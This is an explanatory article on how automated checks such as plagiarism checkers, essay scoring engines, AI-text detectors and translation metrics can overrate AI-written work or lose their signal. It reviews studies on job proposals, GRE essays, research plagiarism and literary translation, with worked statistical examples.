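# When automated checks rate AI output above human work

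## What it means for a monitor's signal to invert

A monitor is any automated tool whose score people use to judge whether work is original, good, truthful or safe. Universities run student papers through plagiarism checkers, testing companies grade essays with software, mail providers filter for phishing, and AI developers use one model's scores to train another. Engineers built and calibrated many of these tools on human work, when little else was available. The same tools now score output from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and those scores do not always mean what they did for human work.

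Checking whether a monitor's score still reflects quality requires a reference standard, which is an independent measure of the same quality, such as blind expert ratings or, for code, a test suite. The monitor's signal has inverted when higher scores go with lower values on the reference standard, so anyone who trusts the score tends to pick the worse work.

| Monitor | What it measures | What users take that to mean |
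|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism checker | Strings of words that match earlier documents | Copying |
| Essay scoring engine | Errors, length, vocabulary | Writing skill and thought |
| Translation quality metric | Closeness to a known good translation or to the original | Accuracy |
| AI-text detector | Predictability of the wording | Machine authorship |
| Filter for false news, toxic language or phishing | Wording typical of known bad messages | Dishonesty or harm |
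| Search ranker | Closeness of a passage to the query | Relevance |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its prompt and training make it respond to | Overall quality |
| Reward model | Features that went with past preferences | What people would prefer |

### Why the scores worked on human writing

Honesty, thought and skill are hard to assess, so a monitor measures a feature that is easier to check. This is sensible as long as the feature is hard to produce without the quality it stands for. A student who can write five hundred words with hardly a slip has usually learned to write, and often to argue as well. A language model produces clean sentences whether or not they contain an argument. In essay scoring, for example, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, attribute one engine's generous marks for AI essays to the essays'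 near-perfect language, despite their "shallow meanings".

The signalling model that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973 explains why features that take effort to produce carry information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies the model to job applications. In this version, able workers find it easier to put effort into an application than weak workers do. Anyone could improve their chances by trying harder, but only able workers find it worth the trouble, so employers can infer ability from the result. If a machine removes the need for effort, employers can no longer infer ability from the same words.

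Some features are linked to quality even though writers don't use them to signal it. For example, people tend to choose less predictable words than language models do. Such a pattern describes a particular group of writers at the time they were measured, and it may not hold for a new group of writers or a new language model.

### Four ways to go wrong

A monitor overscores AI output when its gap in favour of that output is larger than the reference standard supports. If experts rate a set of AI essays half a point above a set of human ones, and a monitor using the same scale rates them a full point above, the monitor overscores the AI essays by half a point.

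In a reversal between sources (who or what produced the work), the monitor ranks AI work above human work while the reference standard ranks the human work higher. A signal is inverted when better work gets lower scores, which can happen even within a set of purely AI-written work. Loss of signal is milder and means that the score no longer correlates with the reference standard in either direction.

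It is easy to confuse a reversal between sources with an inverted signal, and the confusion leads to the wrong repair. Take four invented works:

| Work | Expert rating | Monitor score |
|---|---|---|
| Human essay A | 4 | 1 |
| Human essay B | 5 | 2 |
| AI essay A | 2 | 3 |
| AI essay B | 3 | 4 |

The monitor scores the better essay higher within both the human pair and the AI pair. But it scores both AI essays above both human essays, while the experts rate both human essays higher. Across all four essays, the correlation between score and rating is −0.6, which looks like an inverted signal. Reversing the scores would put the human essays on top, but it would also reverse the correct order within each pair. Subtracting four points from each AI essay's score would put all four in the right order, but that requires knowing which essays are AI-written, which is often unknown.

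### A signal that broke on the job market

Galdin and Silbert had unusually good data on such a failure. The platform Freelancer.com gave them records of about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with about 2.7 million applications, each including a short written proposal. The economists had a language model answer nine questions about a proposal, five on how closely it fitted the job and four on general matters such as clear English. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18, giving no points for fit to near-copies of a worker's other proposals. They used click logs to measure effort as the time between opening the job post and sending the application. The logs also showed who used an AI writing tool that the platform introduced in April 2023.

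Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored 5.16, and effort raised the score, with a coefficient of +0.87 on the logarithm of time spent. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26. Employers had good reason to value higher scores, since among hired workers each extra point went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

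Proposals from the AI tool averaged 11.88, and their coefficient on effort was −0.97. The coefficient also changed sign in comparisons within the same worker, from +0.62 to −0.35. Across all hires in the later period, the link between score and five-star completion fell to about zero, but effort still predicted five-star completion almost as well as before.

Whether the signal counts as inverted or lost depends on what it is compared with. AI-written proposals show an inverted signal when compared with effort, while the market as a whole shows a loss of signal when compared with completed work. The completion result is weaker because it covers only 1,659 later hires and nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have done.

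The language model seems to have measured fit well enough. On a small validation sample, its scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The inference from fit to effort failed, and a more accurate measure of fit would not have fixed it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies how employers reacted to the launch of the same tool. The correlation between a cover letter's tailoring and a callback fell by 51.8%, and the correlation with a job offer became negative. Callbacks and offers reflect what employers believed, so these figures are weak evidence of how good the applicants were. But the drop in the callback correlation also affected letters written without the tool, which suggests that when a feature becomes easy for some writers to produce, it loses value for the others too.

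If a feature only becomes easier to produce, it should stop indicating quality. For the signal to invert, something has to push the feature and the quality in opposite directions. With the proposals, a likely cause is editing. The tool's draft already scores high, so a worker who spends time changing it will mostly lower the score. This is a guess, but it would fit the finding in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that most workers sent the AI draft with little or no change, while those who had written better before the tool arrived spent longer editing.

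Something similar has happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the complexity of preprint abstracts with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance for LLM-assisted papers, even though the LLM-assisted papers had more complex writing on average. The pattern held in three preprint archives and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues call this a reversal, but it is an inverted signal in the terms above because the comparison is among LLM-assisted papers.

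*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) aptly calls what reviewers now face "polished mediocrity", meaning thin studies written as confidently as real contributions. The evidence from preprints is rougher than the evidence from the job market. The preprint researchers inferred LLM use from word frequencies in abstracts, which misses authors who edit heavily, and they do not claim to have shown causation. Their data also stop in June 2024, several generations of models ago.

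### When the higher score is right

When a check scores AI work above human work, only the part of the gap that the reference standard does not support counts as overscoring. The AI essays that Zhong and colleagues examined contained fewer errors of usage and mechanics (punctuation, capitals and the like) than essays by human test-takers, and an engine that rewards correct English should reward them for it. The reference standard also may not favour the human work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that LLM assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship.

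The choice of texts can also make a comparison unfair, for instance when the AI texts are longer or cover easier topics. Researchers usually address this with matched pairs, each containing a human-written and an AI-written version of the same content, so that only authorship and style differ.

### Perplexity

Many detectors, and some explanations of why other monitors favour AI text, rely on one quantity. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a given language model. Such a model assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability P of the whole text. Longer texts have smaller probabilities, so the formula corrects for length. For a text W of n words, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it:

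perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Their example is a language with three words, red, blue and green, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives every word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue and green 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 1.89. On the text "blue blue green blue red", the second model's perplexity rises to about 6.6.

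Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, so a score means very little without the name of the model that produced it. Jurafsky and Martin report values of 962, 170 and 109 for the same newspaper text under three models that used increasing amounts of context.

*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of detectors that need no training on labelled examples. They rely on the observation that machines choose words a model rates as highly probable more consistently than people do. The simplest detector uses the likelihood of the text, which amounts to using perplexity. A more refined one, Fast-DetectGPT, takes the log-probability of the passage, subtracts the value expected if the model had chosen the words in the same places, and divides by the expected spread. The higher the result, the more likely the passage is machine-written, and the user sets the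 threshold for labelling it as such.

### Counting pairs

The reference standard for a detector is the record of who wrote each text, and the usual summary of performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where "positive" means whatever the monitor is looking for, in this case machine text. It equals the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 is inverted.

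Suppose a detector that should score machine text higher gives two human texts 0.70 and 0.60, and two machine texts 0.50 and 0.65. The machine text scores higher in only one of the four human-machine pairs (0.65 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 0.25.

A detector that reliably scored 0.25 would be informative, because reversing its verdicts would give 0.75. But with only two texts on each side, a detector that guessed at random would score 0.25 or worse one time in three, so a score from such a small sample doesn't show that the inversion is reliable. Even an inversion that holds up on a large sample may be specific to one writing model or one kind of text, and reversing the score would then make the detector fail on others.

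AUROC also uses only the order of the scores. It can reveal an inverted or lost signal, but if an essay engine adds a point to every AI essay, their order does not change, and an AUROC computed on those essays alone would not reveal the error. Detecting overscoring requires comparing the size of the gaps between scores.

### Judges and reward models

Two kinds of monitor are themselves language models. One is the language-model judge, a model prompted to score a piece of work or pick the better of two. A judge produced the tailoring score on Freelancer.com. Judges are popular because they can grade millions of texts against a written rubric, which would be impractical for a panel of people.

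A reward model also produces a score, but it learns to score from preference data, typically many pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers then use the score to train other models or to select among their outputs. An error in the score has wider effects than a wrong grade, because a model trained on the score learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overscores.

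An AI monitor may favour text written by AI, a concern that does not arise with a plagiarism checker. Own-model preference is a monitor's extra tendency to favour text from its own model, beyond any preference for AI text in general. A shared preference for AI text is a tendency, common to many different models, to favour AI-written over human-written text. If a monitor picks its own model's essay over a student's, it could be showing either preference, or the essay could be better.

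## Plagiarism checkers and AI-written text

Turnitin, which sells a widely used plagiarism checker, describes its similarity score as an exact match against a large body of content. The score is the share of a document that matches, and it doesn't distinguish copying from quotation. In an example from Seattle Pacific University's *Strategies to Improve Academic Writing by Interpreting Turnitin Similarity Report*, a student who pastes a chunk of a website into a paper scores 20%, while another who quotes and cites several sources correctly scores 22%. A teacher can tell these two papers apart by reading the highlighted matches, but can't check a paper this way if it has no matches.

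### How a checker finds a match

Comparing each new document with every earlier one, character by character, would take too long, so checkers reduce documents to short numerical fingerprints. Moss, a widely used checker for students' program code, uses the method described in *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003). The method also works on prose.

The program first strips out spaces, punctuation and capitals. In the paper's example, "A do run run run, a do run run" becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun". The program then takes every string of k consecutive characters. With k set to 5, there are 17 of these, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr". A hash function turns each string into a number, always the same number for the same characters. An index of all these numbers would be larger than the documents, so the program slides a window along the list of numbers and keeps only the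 smallest in each window. With a window of four, the 17 numbers shrink to five fingerprints, which go into the index with their positions. To check a new document, the program fingerprints it the same way, looks up each fingerprint, and adds up the passages that match.

The program ignores shared strings shorter than k characters, so a working checker needs a k large enough to exclude common phrases. If two documents share a string of at least w + k − 1 characters (eight in the example), where w is the window size, they will always have a fingerprint in common.

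The invented sentences "The drug halved deaths among older patients" and "Mortality in the elderly fell by fifty per cent with treatment" report the same finding, but the longest string they share is the four letters "lder", so even with k at 5 the second would pass as original. A person can reword one sentence in a minute, but rewording a whole paper takes the kind of effort that people who copy are usually trying to avoid. A language model composes new wording by default. Unless it reproduces a passage from its training data, its text will match very little, whether the ideas came from the model, the user or somebody else's article.

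In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023) gave a ChatGPT-based tool the full text of 30 research papers, minus the abstracts, and had it write new abstracts. These shared little wording with the originals, overlapping by 2.1% to 4.4% on average, depending on the format. The comparison covered only the original abstracts, so it would have missed sentences that the tool copied from the body of a paper. Experts rated the AI abstracts 4.72 out of 10 and the originals 8.09, so the low overlap was not a sign of good work.

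### Published abstracts match themselves

Early figures seemed to show that plagiarism checkers rated AI text above human text. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors*, took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and asked ChatGPT to write an abstract for each title. On a free checking website, the real abstracts had a median "plagiarised" score of 62.5% and the ChatGPT abstracts 0%. On iThenticate, a paid checker from Turnitin, the median was 100 for the real abstracts and 27 for the ChatGPT ones.

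These scores mostly show which abstracts were already online. The real abstracts looked copied because they had already been published and the checkers matched them with the published versions, while the AI-written abstracts of invented research looked original. A perfect checker would report a 100% match for every published abstract, including any written by AI.

In a later study, *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran 60 published abstracts on spine surgery through iThenticate, and every one scored 100%. They sensibly compared only the two chatbots with each other. ChatGPT's abstracts averaged 20.7% and those from Google's Bard averaged 32.1%. They counted any score of 15% or more as plagiarism, so 84% of the AI abstracts were classed as plagiarised. Gao and colleagues' low scores make AI text look original,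 but Kim and colleagues called most of it plagiarised on the basis of similar scores from the same checker. Neither conclusion is safe. Abstracts written from little more than a title may well match existing text because they repeat the title and the stock phrases of medical writing, and a percentage alone can't rule that out.

A fair comparison needs human text with no copy in the checker's index. Bašić, Banovac and colleagues (2023), in *Better by You, better than Me?*, had 18 master's students at the University of Split write an essay in Croatian, nine of them with ChatGPT's help. The checker PlagScan matched an average of 11.87% of the text in the ChatGPT group and 9.96% in the other. This difference is small and in the opposite direction from the large gap in the abstract study. But with nine essays per group and scores that varied widely within each, the trial can't rule out a true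 gap of nearly ten percentage points in either direction. The students also mixed the chatbot's text with their own, so the trial tested AI-assisted rather than AI-written essays. Larger trials on unpublished human writing are hard to find, so the size of any real gap in similarity scores is unknown.

### Borrowed methods in new words

Better evidence of failure comes from documents whose ideas people have traced to a source. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research documents, mostly proposals on language technology, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for it. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to one or two earlier papers), with 4 for a method drawn mostly from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose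 work had supposedly been copied, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. Including the cases in which these researchers could not be reached raises the share to 36%.

One of the confirmed cases was a proposal titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It followed a published method step by step but renamed the parts, so a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". An earlier panel of experts had missed the borrowing, having been asked to rate novelty rather than look for sources. That panel had also rated proposals from the same AI system as more novel than human ones on average, so blind expert ratings can be a poor reference standard for originality unless the experts search the literature.

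Telling people to presume plagiarism encourages them to find it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. The 24% figure already includes those corrections. A more serious problem is that the study had no human-written proposals for comparison. Human researchers also rework old methods without credit, and the study can't show whether the AI system did so more often.

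Turnitin did not find the original paper for any of the confirmed cases. Gupta and Pruthi also built a larger test by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They tried Turnitin and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, on 36 of these proposals, and neither detected any. Two language models with access to an academic search engine detected 51% and 69% of the full set. When the researchers also gave the models the source paper, both detected about 89%, which suggests the main difficulty is finding the source.

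All 480 proposals were plagiarised, however, so a program that always answered "plagiarism" would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often the program would wrongly flag original work. Turnitin can find no relevant match for either a disguised copy or an original proposal, so the lack of a match is weaker evidence of originality. An original proposal that quotes its sources may get a higher similarity score than the copy, as in the Seattle Pacific example.

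### Program code

Checkers designed for students' code did very well at detecting human copying. One of them, Moss, ignores spaces, punctuation and variable names, so it catches students who only rename variables. In 2003 Schleimer and colleagues reported that false matches appeared to be nonexistent and that the few missed matches came from software bugs or user error. However, they counted any shared strings as a match and left instructors to decide whether it was cheating.

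Teachers could rely on these checkers because disguising copied code thoroughly was supposed to take more effort than writing it. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) describes a policy based on this assumption in a Purdue University course. Staff don't pursue students who put more effort into cheating than the problem requires, because those students have probably learned the material. A language model can produce new code with no effort from the student, so avoiding detection no longer requires that work.

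Students' honest work can look more suspicious to a plagiarism checker than AI-written code. Dickey describes an experiment where ChatGPT's solutions resembled the students' programs less than those programs resembled one another. He also cites an analysis of exercises with solutions of about ten lines, in which Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar although there was no evidence of cheating. If an instructor reads low similarity as a sign of independent work, the ChatGPT solution ranks above the honest ones. This is the reversal between sources that the abstract study only appeared to show. This reversal is most likely when a problem has one obvious answer.

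As a partial remedy, Dickey's staff generate AI solutions to each problem and add them to the Moss run alongside the students' code, "with decent success". They can guess what a chatbot would write because everyone in the class is answering the same known question, but nobody can do this for an open-ended essay or a research paper.

### Matching by meaning

Newer checkers try to find a source even when the wording has changed. The main public test is a yearly competition at PAN, a workshop on text forensics. It tests only whether systems can find sources. Its organisers don't treat AI authorship as evidence of plagiarism, since researchers legitimately use AI to polish their papers. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four openly available language models write 200 papers, each by merging two to four real ones. Competing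 systems had to find the real papers in a collection of about 100,000.

The main score, nDCG@10, gives credit for true sources among a system's first ten results, with more credit for higher positions and for sources that contributed more. A source with weight r at position i adds (2^r − 1) / log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total, so a perfect list scores 1. If a paper has three sources with weights 2, 1 and 1, and a system puts the main one first but misses the other two, it gets 3 out of a possible 4.13, for a score of 0.73. Most teams often got this result.

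| System | What it compares | nDCG@10 | Share of sources in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number matching (baseline) | Figures that appear in both papers | 0.184 | 17% |
| LinQ (baseline) | Meaning of whole documents | 0.391 | 45% |
| BM25 (baseline) | Words in whole documents, rare ones counting more | 0.553 | 58% |
| FosuAI | Words, paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | 63% |
| ENGsTF | Words and meaning, in chunks | 0.642 | 67% |
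| JLP | Words and meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.799 | 85% |

The systems in the table that measure meaning use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On whole documents, these systems did worse than those that count words. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this is because technical terms survive heavy paraphrasing, and two thirds of the generated papers drew on physics. An essay on a novel would probably contain fewer such terms to match.

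The length of the passages compared also matters. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the same 200 papers through their own versions of these methods. Embeddings of single sentences scored 0.62 with one model and 0.74 with another, while BM25 scored about 0.50. Matching by meaning can recover much of the lost signal when it compares short passages, and in the competition it worked best when combined with word matching.

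Guo and colleagues' own method asks whether a candidate source makes the suspicious text easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of the suspicious text P twice, once alone and once after reading the candidate source S:

gain = log [ probability(P given S) / probability(P) ]

A word with a probability of 0.02 without the source and 0.40 with it contributes log 20, or about 3.0. The method uses the words with the largest gains to reorder a list of likely candidates, and it reached 0.83. That is slightly above the winning entry, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the baselines Guo and colleagues recomputed differ somewhat from the organisers' values.

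The competition's main scores make all these systems look better than they would on unfiltered papers, because the organisers chose papers that still carried recoverable traces of their sources. They also made an unfiltered set of 543 papers, for which one model merged three sources in a single step. On this set, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first true source fell from 0.83 to 0.57 for BM25, and from 0.94 to 0.77 for FosuAI. Some of these papers may have kept so little of their sources that the organisers questioned whether they still counted as plagiarism.

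Every paper in the competition also had sources to find, so the scores don't measure false accusations. Guo and colleagues tested for false accusations using pairs of scientific documents from the previous year's data. When the second document was not a source of the first, BM25 flagged 76% of pairs and whole-document embeddings flagged 66%, compared with about 20% for the new method. A small language model prompted to judge the pairs flagged nearly all of them, which is a reason for caution about the 89% that larger models reached in Gupta and Pruthi's test.

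Shared subject matter causes many of these errors. On 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, BM25 flagged 71% of the pairs and the average gain flagged 63%. Nobody had checked whether the articles shared text, so some of them may have. A classifier that used the whole pattern of gains across words flagged only two pairs, but Guo and colleagues had set aside other pairs from the same news collection to train it. A different version of the classifier scored 0.83 on the PAN papers.

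## Essay scoring engines and translation quality metrics

An essay scoring engine predicts the mark a trained human rater would give an essay. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it works from the essay alone. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1966, when a program called Project Essay Grade predicted raters' marks from word count, sentence length and punctuation. Testing organisations later built engines with richer features, which agreed well with raters on the kinds of essay they were trained on but often did worse on other kinds of writing.

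### From features to a score

ETS, which runs the GRE test for admission to graduate school, marks the test's essays with human raters and an engine called e-rater. Zhong and colleagues, most of whom work at ETS, list seven of its features:

| Feature | What e-rater computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Errors such as run-on sentences and faulty pronouns |
| Usage | Errors such as missing or wrong articles |
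| Mechanics | Errors in capitals, commas, hyphens and the like |
| Style | Repeated or inappropriate words |
| Organisation | Logarithm of the number of discourse units |
| Development | Logarithm of the average length of those units |
| Word complexity | Average word length |

A discourse unit is a stretch of the essay with one job, such as stating the thesis or giving a supporting point. In its simplest form, an engine of this family multiplies each feature f by a weight b and adds up the results:

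score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₇f₇

Developers choose the feature weights that bring an engine's scores closest to the marks raters gave a training set of human essays. Some engines use more elaborate methods than a weighted sum, but developers fit these to human marks too. A feature gets its weight because it correlates with good marks, whether or not raters paid attention to it.

Despite their names, the organisation and development features both measure size. Organisation is the logarithm of the number of units in the essay, and development is the logarithm of their average length, so the two add up to the logarithm of the essay's total length. None of the seven features measures whether the reasons support the conclusion.

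Essay scoring engines score human essays fairly well. Early engines correlated with human graders about as well as two graders did with each other, according to *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025). In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), scores from the engine e-rater had a correlation of 0.67 with raters' scores on the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On the GRE and on Praxis, a test for teachers, e-rater agreed with raters more closely than a prompted GPT-4 did. When essays were grouped by the score raters gave them, e-rater's median score matched the raters' score in every group except the 6s.

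### Two thousand essays from ten models

Zhong and colleagues had ten models answer two GRE questions, including one on whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences. Each model wrote 100 essays per question and was told to aim for about 500 words. GRE raters and e-rater both scored the essays from 0 to 6. The human raters did not know that AI had written any of them.

| Model | Raters' average | e-rater's average | Difference |
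|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The difference between e-rater's scores and the human raters' scores averaged 0.6 points for nine of the models. It was 2.2 points for the original Llama, whose essays were by far the worst of the ten. Raters gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. In the GRE's scoring guide, a 2 may mean that the essay largely disregards the task, and a 4 means a competent analysis.

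Vicuna and Koala are versions of Llama trained further to follow instructions, so comparing them with Llama makes it easier to see what e-rater missed. This training raised human raters' average score by about two points and e-rater's by about half a point. Even without it, Llama made fewer usage and mechanics errors than human test-takers, and its essays were typically about as long as GPT-4o's.

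The study reports no e-rater scores for human essays, so it can't show a reversal in how AI and human essays rank. The claim that e-rater overscores AI essays assumes that it has little or no average error on human essays. Its developers fitted it to do so, and the matching medians suggest they succeeded.

e-rater put the ten models in nearly the same order as the raters did. Only GPT-4o and Gemini changed places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.99, so anyone who checked e-rater by correlation alone would have found almost nothing wrong. Among essays by the same strong model, though, much of the signal disappeared. Raters split GPT-4's essays almost evenly between 4 and 5, while e-rater gave 98% of them a 5.

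Zhong and colleagues also computed the features for 200 human essays from 2021. The models made fewer errors of usage and mechanics than the test-takers, but they were hardly better at grammar, and most were worse at style, which includes repetition. GPT-4o used longer words than the test-takers and typically divided an essay into about 12 units of 44 words, compared with about 8 units of 73 words in the human essays. Length is unlikely to explain the models' high scores, since the human essays were longer than those of any model.

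Subtracting 0.6 points from every AI essay's score would bring nine of the models' averages to within about 0.3 points of the raters', but Llama's would still be 1.6 points too high. Classifiers trained on the features separated a model's unedited essays from human ones with 95% to 99.5% accuracy, provided they had trained on essays by the same model. A testing company could therefore send suspected AI essays to human raters without changing the formula.

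The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, and ETS does not seem to have published a replication with later models or a recalibrated e-rater. In the more recent *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. A scoring model calibrated to human ratings also marked these essays down, but by less. The difference could mean that the model overscored the essays or that staff penalised them for their suspected origin. The second explanation does not apply to the GRE study, whose raters had no reason to suspect AI.

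### Translation metrics that need no reference

Older translation metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human reference translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that these metrics penalise correct translations that use different wording. Developers build learned metrics by further training a language model to predict human ratings of translations from the text. The ratings often come from experts who mark each error and its severity, with a major error typically counting five times as much as a minor one.

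Some learned metrics still use a reference translation. Others use only the original and the translation being scored, so they work on a book that nobody has translated before and can score a human translation and a machine one on equal terms. Two common reference-free metrics are CometKiwi, where a higher score is better, and MetricX-QE, which estimates the amount of error, so a lower score is better.

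Like e-rater, these metrics learn what went with good ratings in the past, but their training data already included plenty of machine output. At WMT, a yearly translation competition, experts rate the human reference along with the machine translations. A translation may therefore be unfamiliar to a metric because of the kind of text it is, rather than because a machine wrote it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar subject areas among the main weaknesses of learned metrics.

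When a metric scores machine translation of general text above human translation, the score may well be correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the expert ratings from WMT. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first for none of three, placing between second and ninth. Metrics and experts can also agree on difficult technical material. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the Greek physician Galen, both ranked the same model first.

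### Novels

Literary translation is harder to score because a good translator often departs from the wording of the original. For *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), Thai, Karpinska and colleagues collected 121,385 paragraphs from 118 novels, each with at least two published English translations and a version by Google Translate. Three professional translators, who did not know that any version came from a machine, compared a human and a Google version of 150 paragraphs and preferred the human one 84% of the time. Nearly half of the errors they identified were overly literal translations. Some errors were worse. When the male narrator's heart stops hammering in Zamyatin's *We*, Google's version reads "It calmed her down and her heart stopped beating."

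The researchers then scored each human translation and Google's version against the other human translations of the same paragraph. BLEU scored Google's version higher for 62% of paragraphs, and BLONDE, a metric meant to reward coherence across sentences, did so for 63%. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored the human version higher 54% of the time, only slightly above chance. All three metrics needed references, so a free human translation may have scored lower simply because it shared fewer words with the others than a literal one did.

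Machine translation has improved greatly since then. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and used it to translate the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Fifteen avid readers each took two of the novels and read about 8,000 words in both the published English translation and the machine version, without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the two versions of the same text side by side in passages of about 300 words.

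Two readers judged each of 386 passages, and 522 of the 772 judgments (68%) favoured the human translation. Readers also preferred the human version of the whole excerpt by 19 to 11, but that margin could be chance. They correctly identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, so recognising it is unlikely to explain their preference. The machine's share of the passage judgments ranged from 4% to 88% between books, so readers didn't favour the published translation for every book.

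Every metric gave the machine translations the better average score:

| Metric | Human | Machine | Better if | Rank correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA | 0.920 | 0.996 | Higher | −0.124 |
| MetricX-QE, whole passages | 8.657 | 8.347 | Lower | −0.075 |
| MetricX-QE, paragraph average | 5.671 | 5.184 | Lower | −0.216 |
| CometKiwi, paragraph average | 0.722 | 0.760 | Higher | −0.318 |

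These readers ranked the human and machine translations in the opposite order to the metrics. But most of them knew none of the original languages, so they could judge only the English, whereas the metrics also reflect faithfulness to the original. A machine version might be more accurate but less enjoyable. The translators in the 2022 study could read the originals and still favoured the human versions, though the machine translations in that study came from a much weaker system.

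### A metric used as a quality gate

Another problem with LiTransProQA's score is that the machine translations had already been checked and revised using a version of the same test. LiTransProQA has a language model answer questions about a translation, for instance on its faithfulness and voice. In the translation pipeline, GPT-5.4 answered 25 such questions about each chunk of text. A chunk passed this check only if no answer was "no" and at most five were "maybe", and the pipeline revised chunks that failed, within a limited number of rounds. Using a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the final evaluation helps a little, but one would expect a near-perfect score like 0.996 from translations revised to satisfy similar questions, and the published translations had no such revision.

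CometKiwi and MetricX-QE were not used in the gate, and they also rated the machine translations above the human ones. Ferstler and colleagues tried four simpler set-ups with no gate, in which GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the text and then edited its own draft. Across the evaluation novels and 16 others, these set-ups scored between 0.766 and 0.773 on CometKiwi, compared with 0.726 for the human translations. On MetricX-QE, where lower is better, they scored between 4.76 and 5.07, compared with 5.73 for the human translations. The gated pipeline scored 5.11 on MetricX-QE, slightly worse than all four, so the gate does not explain why these metrics rate machine translation higher. However, no reader compared the ungated translations with the human ones, so their better scores alone don't show that the metrics were wrong.

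### What the negative correlations mean

The correlations in the table are values of Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of comparisons where the metric and readers agree minus the share where they disagree. As with the four invented essays earlier, a general bias towards machine text can be enough to make τ negative. Suppose readers prefer the human version of 70 passages out of 100, while a metric scores the machine version higher for 80, with no connection between the two sets of results. The metric will match the readers' preference on about 38 passages and differ on about 62, giving a τ of −0.24. Ferstler and colleagues note that when readers clearly agreed, they usually preferred the human translation, whereas the metrics scored the machine translation higher. The correlations therefore don't show whether a metric can distinguish a good machine translation from a bad one.

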